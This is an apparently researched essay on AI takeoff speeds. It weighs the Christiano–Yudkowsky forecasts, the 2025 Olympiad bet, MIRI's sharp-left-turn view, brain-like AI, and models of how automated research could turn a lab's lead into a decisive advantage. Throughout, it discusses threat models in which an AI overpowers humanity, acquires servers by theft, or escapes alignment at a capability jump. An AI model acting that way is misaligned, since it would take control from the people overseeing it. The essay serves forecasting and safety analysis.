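*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects more broadly to using world output in this way. People could lose control of the future before economic growth speeds up, and the test result would then come too late to be useful.

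### The Olympiad bet

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for a disagreement that would be settled within a few years, but they had trouble finding one. Yudkowsky suggested several events that he thought were more likely in Christiano's view of the future than in his own, including ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year and a single training run costing $10 trillion. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he didn't expect such a training run until after people had already faced the danger from misaligned AI. They also found nothing that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and that would be settled in time.

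The two sides settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for pre-university students. Contestants try to solve six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each, for a maximum of 42 points.

Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would reach a gold-medal score under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. The bet grew out of an existing challenge that also required developers to publish the AI beforehand, but Yudkowsky wanted to forecast only whether the technical ability existed. Christiano separately gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually problem 6.

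The deadline caused some confusion because both men had at one point mentioned the end of 2025. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, Christiano said he had meant an AI built before the contest.

The results of July 2025 met the stricter reading. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google DeepMind's model had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points. The contest's coordinators graded its answers. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced the same score for an experimental model. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI hadn't entered the contest and ran its own evaluation. It also reported that only 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold.

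The year before, Google had scored 28 points with a more specialised system that took longer than the rules allow. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) describes the new models as general-purpose language models that worked without outside tools, and notes that prediction markets had given gold a low probability that year.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned against careless comparisons with the students, because a team's score could improve greatly if its leader gave it more time, suggested promising approaches or submitted only the best of several attempts. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs, so outsiders had to trust the company about many details. Google had given its model general hints and a collection of good solutions to earlier problems. But Google's official result didn't depend on OpenAI's account, and Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve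 to yes.

Yudkowsky gains credit because he gave an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did. Judging by this bet alone, someone who had trusted both men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano called this one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained much less, since his 92% probability of that outcome was only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%.

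Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from about 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social conditions than on slow, smooth improvement from scaling.

One bet is limited evidence. Yudkowsky had given gold only a 16% chance, so he did not expect it either. Christiano described his own forecast as an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few companies had invested in automated theorem proving, so the result shows little about whether progress is continuous in areas where many companies compete. Neither model solved problem 6, which fits Christiano's lower probability for the hardest problem.

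The result also fits poorly with a local takeoff, because two companies using somewhat different methods got the same score on the same problems. Progress in mathematics was faster than Christiano expected, but it was not confined to one lab.

### How fast MIRI staff expected takeoff to be

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who used to work at MIRI, recalled in 2025 that he had understood Yudkowsky in those years to be predicting that AI would go from almost useless for intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. Shlegeris thought that many predictions by people around MIRI only made sense on that assumption, and he wished everyone had been clearer about what they were predicting. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, once gave a similar picture of a hard takeoff, in which an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved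 the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun.

That version of the forecast has failed. Language models have been doing useful intellectual work since at least 2023, and more than three years later none can overpower humanity. One reply was that the best models could barely reason until late 2024 and reached Olympiad gold about eight months later, so progress from there to beyond human ability might still take only a few years. That may be true, but it would be much slower than the forecast Shlegeris remembered. Yudkowsky can still expect a jump from a higher starting level, but that is a different forecast from a jump that starts with an AI almost incapable of thought.

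The same 2025 discussion included a quick grading of the 2021 exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano came out mildly ahead because he had expected more revenue and investment before AGI and a smoother rise in coding ability. Yudkowsky was credited with the Olympiad bet but was hard to grade because he had mostly avoided confident predictions.

Seven of the forecasts have a clear result. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc and about AI coming before emulations, and he was closer than Christiano on the Olympiad gold medal. Hanson was right about shared knowledge, shared algorithms and computing power. Christiano was right to give low odds to an AI solving the hardest Olympiad problem. Four more forecasts were too vague to score. These were the three unclear questions in the 2023 scorecard and Christiano's expectation of large economic effects, which had no amounts or dates. Christiano's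 output test is exact, but nobody can apply it yet.

The forecasts Hanson got right matter most for the local-takeoff premise, because two of them remove reasons Yudkowsky gave for expecting improvements to stay inside one project. The Olympiad result supports Yudkowsky's view of how fast AI would progress, but not his view that the progress would be local.

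## Does the decisive jump still lie ahead?

A decisive jump could still lie ahead. People who expect one have mostly responded to the record since 2019 by placing it at a point that no AI has reached yet, and smooth progress below that point can't prove them wrong. Yudkowsky put the threshold at self-improvement, Nate Soares of MIRI later put it at general intelligence, and Steven Byrnes expects the jump to come from a different kind of AI. Each argument has a good counterargument, and together these make a sudden jump less likely but don't rule it out. The smooth record also counts somewhat against the people who expected a jump, and how much depends on what their view implied beforehand.

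### The chain reaction

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned his earlier comparison with a nuclear pile into a question about returns. Physicists use k for the average number of further neutrons each neutron leads to. In the AI version, k is the number of further improvements each improvement makes possible.

Suppose an AI starts with 100 improvements to its own design, and each round of improvements leads to the next:

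| Round | New improvements if k = 0.9 | Total so far | New improvements if k = 1.1 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 59 | 469 | 161 | 772 |
| 10 | 35 | 686 | 259 | 1,853 |
| 15 | 21 | 815 | 418 | 3,595 |
| 20 | 12 | 891 | 673 | 6,400 |

If k is 0.9, the total never passes 1,000, however many rounds follow. If k is 1.1, it has no limit.

Yudkowsky described three possible worlds. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy would. In the "intelligence combustion", k is a little above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. AIs gradually do more of the world's thinking and growth speeds up, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny part. Yudkowsky attributed roughly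 this view to Hanson. His own view was the "intelligence explosion", in which k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly.

The speed of the returns matters as much as their size. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first man-made chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, with k at 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. They had that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had reached a k of 1.0006 on their own, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, gains that require a new chip factory are like the late neutrons, while gains it can make at once, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on more servers, are like the prompt ones.

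Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns came mainly from evolution. Natural selection didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence don't seem to become drastically harder. He admitted that this was a great simplification. He also wrote that he wasn't arguing by analogy from uranium to AI. The uranium pile illustrates how a threshold can work, but it isn't evidence about whether AI has one.

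Even in this model, people could see the threshold coming. When k is below 1, the total is the first batch multiplied by 1/(1 − k), so a k of 0.5 doubles the first batch, 0.9 multiplies it by ten and 0.99 by a hundred. Each time Fermi's team pulled the control rod out a little further, the neutron level rose and then settled at a higher value. If k for AI rises gradually, AI research should speed up a great deal before k reaches 1. There would be no such warning only if k rose in large steps, for example from 0.5 to 1.5 between one model and the next.

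Paul Christiano wrote in 2022 that even very weak systems can have a k above 1, so he thinks the question to ask is how long each improvement takes, rather than when k passes 1. At k = 1.1, the number of improvements per round doubles after a little more than seven rounds, which is about 15 years if a round takes two years and about a week if it takes a day. Christiano expects k to be above 1 well before takeoff, and he expects progress to start slowly and keep accelerating. On this view, the pace of AI research done by people is a reasonable starting point for forecasting the speed of takeoff.

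A chain reaction also doesn't have to be local. Yudkowsky asked whether k could exceed 1 for a single AI or for a global population of AIs, and the arithmetic is the same for both. If each lab's improvements reach its rivals within a few months, the reaction runs through the whole industry. One lab would get far ahead only if it completed rounds of improvement much faster than those improvements reached its rivals.

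### Chimpanzees and humans

By 2022 MIRI's argument for a decisive jump no longer relied on self-improvement. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger wrote that people might "fumble their way" to an AGI that can do extraordinary things before it does much to improve itself. If the first AGI is complicated and messy, it might work out how to build lethal nanotechnology before it understands its own design. They said MIRI had emphasised self-improvement because it was a simple answer to people who thought AI could never far exceed humans. They also conceded that MIRI had been slow to see how far deep learning might go. Soares recalls putting the chance that deep learning would lead all the way to AGI at between 10% and 40% in January 2015.

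One reader objected that this account made self-improvement sound too much like a debating point, because around 2006 the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) was raising money to build a self-improving AI of its own. The reader was right about the history, so MIRI did change its view, but that doesn't make its later view wrong.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares called the revised view the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point one team's AI will start to work well in areas far from its training, and will master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. It probably won't need special training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without having evolved to build rockets. The turn doesn't require self-improvement either, since humans became far more capable than every other animal without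 being able to redesign their own brains.

Soares expects the AI's alignment to fail when the jump happens. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but people want good food and sex, and they invented contraception once they were clever enough. He argues that very different kinds of training all teach the same useful ways of thinking, because those ways work everywhere, but that nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards the ones its developers wanted. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes reviews this argument alongside the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. He traces part of the disagreement to how far each side assumes that AI will act on its own or under supervision. These arguments concern what a jump would do to alignment and give no extra reason to expect one.

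Soares raised the obvious gradualist objection himself. Before a small team has an AI that can master bioengineering, a government or some other large organisation should have a slightly worse one, which would stop any single AI from taking control of the future. He replied that in the one real example of intelligence developing, capabilities rose sharply. Once humans began to build machines, they quickly surpassed other animals in flying speed, altitude and the weight they could carry. He mentioned some common answers, such as that evolution doesn't search intelligently or that culture was a trick nobody can repeat, but chose not to argue with them there. His case for a jump therefore still depends heavily on the comparison Yudkowsky used against Hanson in 2008.

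Christiano explains that comparison by arguing that chimpanzees are nearly useless for human work because evolution never selected them for it. AI developers do try to make every model useful, so the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee should already do a good part of what its successor will do.

Language models fit this explanation well. They did mediocre work in a huge range of subjects before they did excellent work in any of them, and companies paid for the mediocre work. Soares told Christiano in 2022 that GPT-3 had only a shallow version of the reasoning that makes an AI dangerous. That was a reasonable view of GPT-3, but it gets harder to defend for later models as they do more of the work that seemed to require deeper reasoning.

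Soares also expected a threshold because the sciences seem to draw on the same mental machinery, an argument that doesn't depend on chimpanzees. He would be extremely surprised if a method for building an AI that matched human astrophysicists in general couldn't also be used to build one that matched biochemists. An AI that crossed the threshold in one science would then soon cross it in the others.

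The abilities of recent AI are less even than this suggests. By late 2026 OpenAI had a model that wrote research papers in mathematics, while METR's staff had asked AI to design tests and found none of them useful. The comparison is loose, because mathematics needs no experiments and a program can often check the answer. Soares was also talking about AI that matches people across a whole science, which may not exist yet. But so far AI has gained skills one after another.

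When Christiano pressed him, Soares said that the threshold to watch is whichever comes first: the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't, the one for self-improvement, or one that nobody has foreseen. He guessed that he or Yudkowsky had not distinguished these in earlier writing. He also thought that self-improvement would start more easily in a small, clean design than in a huge neural network that nobody understands. The deep learning era may therefore have delayed the self-improvement threshold, which MIRI used to emphasise.

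Christiano asked why AI should be so much better at AI research than at other work. Yudkowsky had once suggested that people are poor programmers for their level of intelligence, because the brain has an area for vision but none for code. An AI with an equivalent area for code might have become very good at programming while it was still weak at other work. But the AI systems that now write code learned from human programmers and use much the same tools and style. Christiano expects AI to speed up research slightly before it speeds it up radically. He also expects a single innovation to cut the computing power needed for an impressive result by a factor of two or perhaps ten, rather than a hundred.

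Another reader thought AI might skip the stage of being slightly helpful. Prediction error falls smoothly, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. The first model that can combine papers from two fields might come up with five good ideas, when the previous model had none. Christiano doubted that combining fields would help that much. Since then, models have spent several years as assistants to human researchers, so AI did not skip that stage.

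### A different kind of AI

Byrnes can accept nearly everything in the record since 2019 because he thinks it concerns the wrong technology. He doesn't believe language models will ever become superintelligent, even with better training and tools. He expects someone to eventually discover an algorithm that learns as the human brain does, and he expects it to take off very fast.

Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has roughly the same structure throughout, and the whole design has to fit in a fairly small genome. Not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans used this one design to invent farming, computers and rockets, though it didn't evolve for any of them. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" and that language models lack it. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of what the layers of the cortex do, but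 nobody has turned one into a program that can do what the cortex does.

Byrnes expects a jump because of how a brain-like AI would learn. A language model imitates human writing, so it becomes useful early, but its abilities tend to level off near what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, much as AlphaGo Zero did with Go. For a long time it would do nothing that language models couldn't do better, and it would attract little money or attention. By the time it did something impressive, nearly all the difficult research would be done. Byrnes guesses that superintelligence would then be only 0 to 30 person-years of work away. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

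He expects at most two years to pass between the new approach seeming irrelevant and superintelligence. The transition might even happen within a single training run, and he thinks the training could need little more computing power than one gaming graphics chip provides. His forecast doesn't depend on AI improving itself, because he expects the decisive step to come before a brain-like AI is good enough at AI research to matter.

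Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it yet. He says that valuable ideas sometimes go unnoticed for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did, and that others are hard to find. For example, a $1 million prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even though the proof might turn out to be short.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered that a new paradigm would also pass through weaker versions. The first version might need a thousand times as much computing power as the brain to match top human experts. Its developers would run it on the largest computers available and combine it with language models, so it would partly continue the existing trend. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody with a far larger cluster would have trained a system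 that automates big parts of AI research. Greenblatt also doubted that a method with a simple core would be quick to develop. Someone could explain much of how modern language models work in a 30-page guide, but researchers needed many years to develop them.

Both men used Go as an example. Byrnes pointed out that AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to become far better than any human. Greenblatt estimated that going from a good player, two standard deviations above the median, to a program far beyond the best human, at about seven and a half, would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He expects future AI near the level of top humans to gain about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, an equally large climb would take almost 40,000 times as much.

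How fast such a climb is depends on how much computing power the first impressive system needs. If it runs on one gaming chip, its developers can easily get a hundred times more computing power, which they couldn't do if it already needed one of the world's largest data centres. Byrnes and Greenblatt therefore disagree most about how efficient that first system would be, and nobody can measure this until someone builds it.

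Byrnes suggested that language models are like the older Go programs and that the new paradigm would be like AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies a different future from the one Byrnes describes. Language models would first automate a large part of human work, and then a new method using enormous amounts of computing power would overtake them within a year or two. That would still be a fast takeoff, but very different from a small team surprising the world from a basement.

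One commenter also argued from biology that progress would be gradual. Evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that helped individually. Another commenter replied that engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines that also worked, but somebody who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Similarly, people may not rediscover the parts of the brain's algorithm in the order evolution found them. This is a good defence of Byrnes's scenario, but it shows only that the scenario is possible.

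More generally, Christiano guesses that on problems people care about, about 10% of progress, measured in multiples, comes from big jumps and 90% from fairly smooth improvement. A critic replied that an investor in horses could have said the same in the late 1800s. Early cars were poor and most people ignored them, until they improved enough to replace horses. A single large exception can be decisive even if most progress is smooth.

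But cars were visible for years before they became dominant, and a new method usually starts out worse than the old one. If it improves faster, it eventually overtakes the old one. At that point, a graph of the best available technology gets steeper but doesn't jump, as may have happened with reasoning models. Byrnes's argument requires the new method to be far ahead almost as soon as anyone notices it, which is much rarer.

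Greenblatt considers a large, sudden advance in AI much more likely than a small team reaching superintelligence on its own. He gives about a 3% chance that a team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 top-end AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gives a 10% chance that a sudden advance equal to at least two years of ordinary AI progress happens before AI can fully automate AI research, and a 20% chance that one happens before extreme superintelligence.

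Byrnes expects the takeoff to be local as well as sharp, but his assumptions make a local takeoff harder. If one gaming chip is enough, tens of thousands of groups could train such an AI once they knew the method. DeepSeek followed OpenAI's first reasoning models within four months, so if the takeoff lasted two years, many groups would probably join in before it ended. If it lasted a week, nobody would have time to copy the leader. A local takeoff therefore requires either a duration at the short end of Byrnes's range or a team that keeps its method secret for unusually long.

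### MIRI's case in 2025

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that AI with human-level generality will probably lead quickly to superintelligence. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains. An AI can also copy, redesign and update its own software, so self-improvement is still part of the argument, but it is only one of several reasons.

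None of these reasons requires a small team or a single leading project. If three labs reached human level in the same month, all three would have fast chips and software they could change. This version of the argument keeps the claims about speed and AI's ability to overpower people, but it doesn't depend on one project outgrowing the rest.

MIRI's main historical example is again the rapid rise of Go programs past the best professionals. Critics replied that Go is unusual, and that even there the speed of the rise depends on where you start counting. Go programs could play reasonably well by 2009, eight years before AlphaGo Zero. Chess programs were comparable to human players in the mid-1960s and took about 40 years to become far better than everyone. A defender of the essay accepted that its original wording was exaggerated and suggested saying instead that people usually can't compete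 after "just a handful of years".

Buck Shlegeris thought this correction mattered a great deal. If AIs about as capable as people exist for several years before much stronger ones, the danger will be more obvious by the time superintelligence arrives, and researchers will have had time to study misaligned systems and use AI to help with alignment. One critic estimated that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Others thought the danger would be much the same with or without the window, because people would still get only one chance with the first AI that could take over.

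Language models have spent a long time near human ability in some kinds of work. GPT-4 could write competent essays and simple programs in early 2023. More than three years later, the best models are better than most people at many tasks, but they still can't replace a good researcher. AI progressed faster in mathematics, going from Olympiad problems to research papers in about two years.

MIRI can fairly reply that no current AI has human-level generality, so the quick stage hasn't begun. MIRI also said that weak AIs would have a strange mix of skills above and below human level, and today's models have such a mix. But Go and chess were narrow skills too. If narrow skills are evidence about how long AI spends near human level, the slower cases count as much as Go.

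### Can smooth progress count against a later jump?

Christiano told Soares in 2022 that nothing seemed able to contradict Soares's view "until the end of days". He said that in that case it would be fair not to count current evidence against the view, but he would also need some other reason to believe it.

Soares had partly anticipated the complaint. He named in advance some results that he wouldn't treat as evidence against his view, such as a language model that answers moral questions well. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his view. He might also change his mind if AI passed some threshold of ability without a sharp turn, but he couldn't say which threshold. He admitted it was inconvenient that people who doubt his view now will probably go on doubting it until it is too late.

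Byrnes defended a similar position in 2023. The law of conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, he argued, and that isn't a flaw in the law. Likewise, a belief in fast takeoff doesn't predict how much money language models will make. Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed can't be independent of what language models do to the economy. If they transform the world before brain-like AI arrives, the takeoff was slow, whatever happens next. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore think such a transformation unlikely, and should lose confidence as it gets closer. Christiano is right about this, though revenue from language models is still far too small to settle whether takeoff will be slow.

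Invented numbers can again show how much the record matters. Suppose that in 2019 someone thought a jump three times as likely as gradual progress, and would have given the record since then a probability of 0.3 if a jump was coming and 0.8 if progress was going to stay gradual. The odds after seeing the record are

3 × 0.3/0.8 = 1.125

or about 1.1 to 1, a probability of 53%. If the record was equally likely under both views, the odds stay at 3 to 1.

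The figure of 0.3 can hide two very different beliefs about the jump. Suppose two-thirds of this person's confidence in a jump was in the older version, in which a weak AI improves itself and suddenly takes off, and the other third was in a jump at some later threshold.

| View | Weight before | Probability of the record | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump from weak AI | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Jump at a later threshold | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
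| Gradual progress | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two kinds of jump now have a combined weight of 0.9, against 0.8 for gradual progress, so the odds are again about 1.1 to 1. But almost all of the weight on a jump is now on the later one. More smooth progress won't reduce it, because a later jump and gradual progress both predict smooth progress until AI gets near the threshold. Christiano can therefore be right that the evidence has counted against the people who expected a jump, while Soares is right that it has barely counted against his present view.

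Yudkowsky said in advance that smooth progress up to average human ability would count somewhat against him, so nobody who took their expectations from him in 2008 can claim that the record was equally likely whether or not he was right. Soares also conceded in 2022 that he was losing "a few Bayes points each day" to Christiano, who was more confident that language models would take each next small step.

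Small pieces of evidence can add up. If each day's news were 1.001 times as likely on Christiano's view as on the rival view, four years of independent days would favour his view by a factor of 4.3, more than enough to overturn odds of 3 to 1 against it. The real factor would be smaller because the days aren't independent, and once a trend is well established, another day of it adds very little evidence.

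Gradualists predicted heavy investment before powerful AI, while the view that a small team would suddenly break through implied nothing about it. Greenblatt thought that the investment since then, which is one part of the evidence, favoured gradualism by about 2 to 1. Someone who had put the odds of a jump at 3 to 1 in favour would lower them to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Someone who started at 99 to 1 would still be 98% confident.

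Further progress can test the prediction of a jump only if the people who expect one name something that AI shouldn't be able to reach by small steps. Soares came close to doing so in 2022. He didn't think language models could get as far as fully automated programming, and he said he would be surprised if coding assistants improved smoothly until they could build something as complex as Twitter without help. Models can now finish some software tasks that take a person a working week. If they go on to build and maintain whole systems of Twitter's size with no break in the trend, Soares's view should lose much more credibility than it has so far.

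Byrnes has made an even clearer prediction, that language models will never start a company by themselves and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue. If they do, he loses his main reason for treating the current record as irrelevant. He will have been right about the most important point if language models stop improving well short of that and a new method quickly passes them.

Gradualists also need to say how much time they expect between one stage and the next, and how large a jump would prove them wrong. A slightly weaker AI could precede every stronger one by only a week, which would be too little time for anyone to prepare. Greenblatt's threshold of two years' progress is a usable standard for the size of a jump. He equates it with roughly a 400-fold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The largest departures from trend so far were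 equal to only months of progress. A single advance equal to two years of progress would be strong evidence against gradualism. If AI comes to do all AI research without such an advance, a decisive jump before that point will look much less likely.

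## Could automated AI research turn a small lead into a decisive one?

Automated research could make a small lead decisive if it made the leader's research many times faster and rivals couldn't soon do the same. If every lab's research sped up at once, rivals would need less time to catch up to where the leader is now. If each lab sped up only on reaching the same level of AI, the leader would stay the same number of months ahead but make much more progress in those months. AI did a growing part of AI research in 2026, but the best public estimate suggests that its contribution is still too small to keep progress accelerating by itself. That estimate is rough, and a plausible change to one of its inputs would reverse the conclusion.

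### How the same head start can grow or shrink

Suppose two labs follow the same path three months apart. At today's pace, the leader is about 4 points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Now suppose research becomes ten times faster at any lab whose AI reaches a certain level. Once both labs have passed that level, the follower still reaches each new level three months after the leader, but the leader is about 38 points ahead, a distance that would take a lab two and a half years to cover at today's pace.

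The gap widens during the three months when only the leader has passed that level. In that time the leader makes 30 months' worth of progress, measured at today's pace, while the follower makes three months' worth and reaches that level. If the follower then speeds up too, it can cover those 30 months' worth in three calendar months. If it can't speed up, it falls behind by another nine months' worth of progress every month.

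Research might also speed up for all labs at once, for example because they publish their ideas or buy the same AI tools. The follower could then take nine days to do the three months of work that originally separated it from the leader.

| Whose research becomes ten times faster | Leader's advantage, in months of progress at today's pace | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
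|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 3 | 3 months |
| Everyone's, at the same moment | 3 | 9 days |
| Each lab's, on reaching the same level | 30 | 3 months |
| Only the leader's | 30 after three months, and growing | 30 months or more |

Only the last row gives a lead that keeps growing in calendar time, as in Yudkowsky's picture. The third row could still lead to a local takeoff if 30 months' worth of progress is enough for the leader to overpower everyone else within three months.

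Theft could erase any of these leads. A rival that stole the leader's model would catch up that day, however fast the leader's research was, though it would need enough chips to run the model on the same scale. Distilling a commercially available model helps a rival less, because the seller can keep a newer one for its own researchers. A lab whose AI made its research ten times faster would have a strong reason to do that, even if it lost some revenue.

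A sudden tenfold jump is also a simplification. Suppose instead that a lab's research speed doubles with every 12 months' worth of progress, measured at today's pace, and that the follower is again three months behind on the same path. After six months the leader works 1.5 times as fast as today and is 4 months of progress ahead. After a year it works 3.3 times as fast and is 8 months ahead, and after 15 months it works 7.5 times as fast and is 14 months ahead. The formula gives an infinite speed in the eighteenth month, so it must fail before then. But most of the gap opens near the end, after a year in which the leader doesn't look unusually far ahead.

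Followers may be slower from the start. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Both estimates can be right if the rival progresses more slowly than the leader.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

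In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* had raised the same possibility in 2016.

Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's suggestion that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860, when iron-hulled steamships had arrived. A country 30 years ahead of all others could therefore have conquered them. If everything happens 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and at 100 times faster, about four months should be.

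Technology projects often have leads of that length. Kokotajlo also didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up nearly as much as research, since people and institutions would work much as they do now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb. Kokotajlo saw at least a 30% chance that some project could gain a decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff.

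One reader objected that Germany's 1939 army would soon have collapsed if sent back to 1910, because the trade and supplies it relied on didn't exist yet. Christiano also argued that a project that keeps its inventions to itself still needs chips, energy and other companies' technology. He expected projects that traded to advance much faster than projects that used their inventions only in-house. Another reader thought a lab could trade by selling the use of its AI while keeping its methods secret, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could tax the whole booming economy to pay for one secretive project.

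None of these readers found the mistake that later led Kokotajlo to withdraw the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Two labs that each rely on their own discoveries are like two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the time between them stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, most of the acceleration comes from something like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the time between them shrinks greatly.

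On Kokotajlo's assumptions, as progress sped up, the lead a project needs for a decisive advantage would shrink, but so would the lead it has. Keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. He concluded that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely takeoff is shared, which is close to the opposite of his original argument.

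He kept part of the original view. He thought it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also pointed out that a company doesn't have to defeat a government in a war, because it might use its technology to gain control of one through lobbying, activism and some trickery. Christiano agreed that a major country could plausibly pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

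The correction depends on most ideas being public, and automated research could change that. Human researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. An idea that a lab's own AI finds and uses inside the company has fewer ways to reach rivals. They might still find the same idea with their own AI, but they would then be relying on their own research rather than on public ideas.

### When one improvement pays for the next

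Everything so far assumes that research becomes much faster. Whether AI could speed it up that much on a fixed stock of chips depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Software is more efficient when an AI needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability.

Suppose AI does all the research. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles. If r is 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last one. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, because the extra researchers don't make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

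If researchers never duplicate one another's work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the table below, the first doubling takes six months. The last column compares the leader, as it completes its tenth doubling, with a rival three months behind on the same path.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Leader's software compared with the rival's |
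|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 19.7 months | 87 months | 1.02 times as efficient |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 2.6 times |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 8 days | 32 times |

An r slightly above 1 is therefore enough for acceleration, but not enough to make a three-month lead overwhelming.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past rates of improvement that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, even with no additional chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, used a simulation to estimate the size of the effect, with r starting somewhere between 0.4 and 3.6. They guess there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about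 a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. The tenfold speed-up used above is close to their 20% case. With a threefold speed-up, a three-month lead would equal nine months of progress at today's pace.

Their result also depends on how far software can improve before it reaches physical and mathematical limits. They estimated this partly by interviewing people about how much more efficient software could become than the brain. One of the two later agreed with a critic that the uncertainty is far wider than the simulation allowed, which would raise the probability of very large intelligence explosions.

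In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate r from the companies' recent history. Software efficiency and research effort, counting both staff and chips, had each roughly tripled every year, which puts r at about 1, the dividing line. But they also cite a newer estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year once every stage of development is included. If research effort still only triples, r is about 2.

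### What could hold the leader back

Full automation might not make research as fast as it is in these models. Eth and Davidson note that training a new AI from scratch takes months and that testing ideas often requires a lot of computing power, though they think labs might find ways around both obstacles.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the time needed for one cycle, in which an AI builds its successor and the successor takes over the work. Progress can become faster than exponential while this time stays fixed, but it can't approach infinity within a finite time unless the cycles keep getting shorter. In the table above, the tenth doubling takes eight days if r is 2, which is impossible while each doubling requires a training run of several months.

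A lead also matters more when the cycle is shorter. If each cycle takes three months, a lab three months ahead has an AI one generation better than its rival's, but if the cycle shrinks to two weeks, the same lead makes its AI about six generations better.

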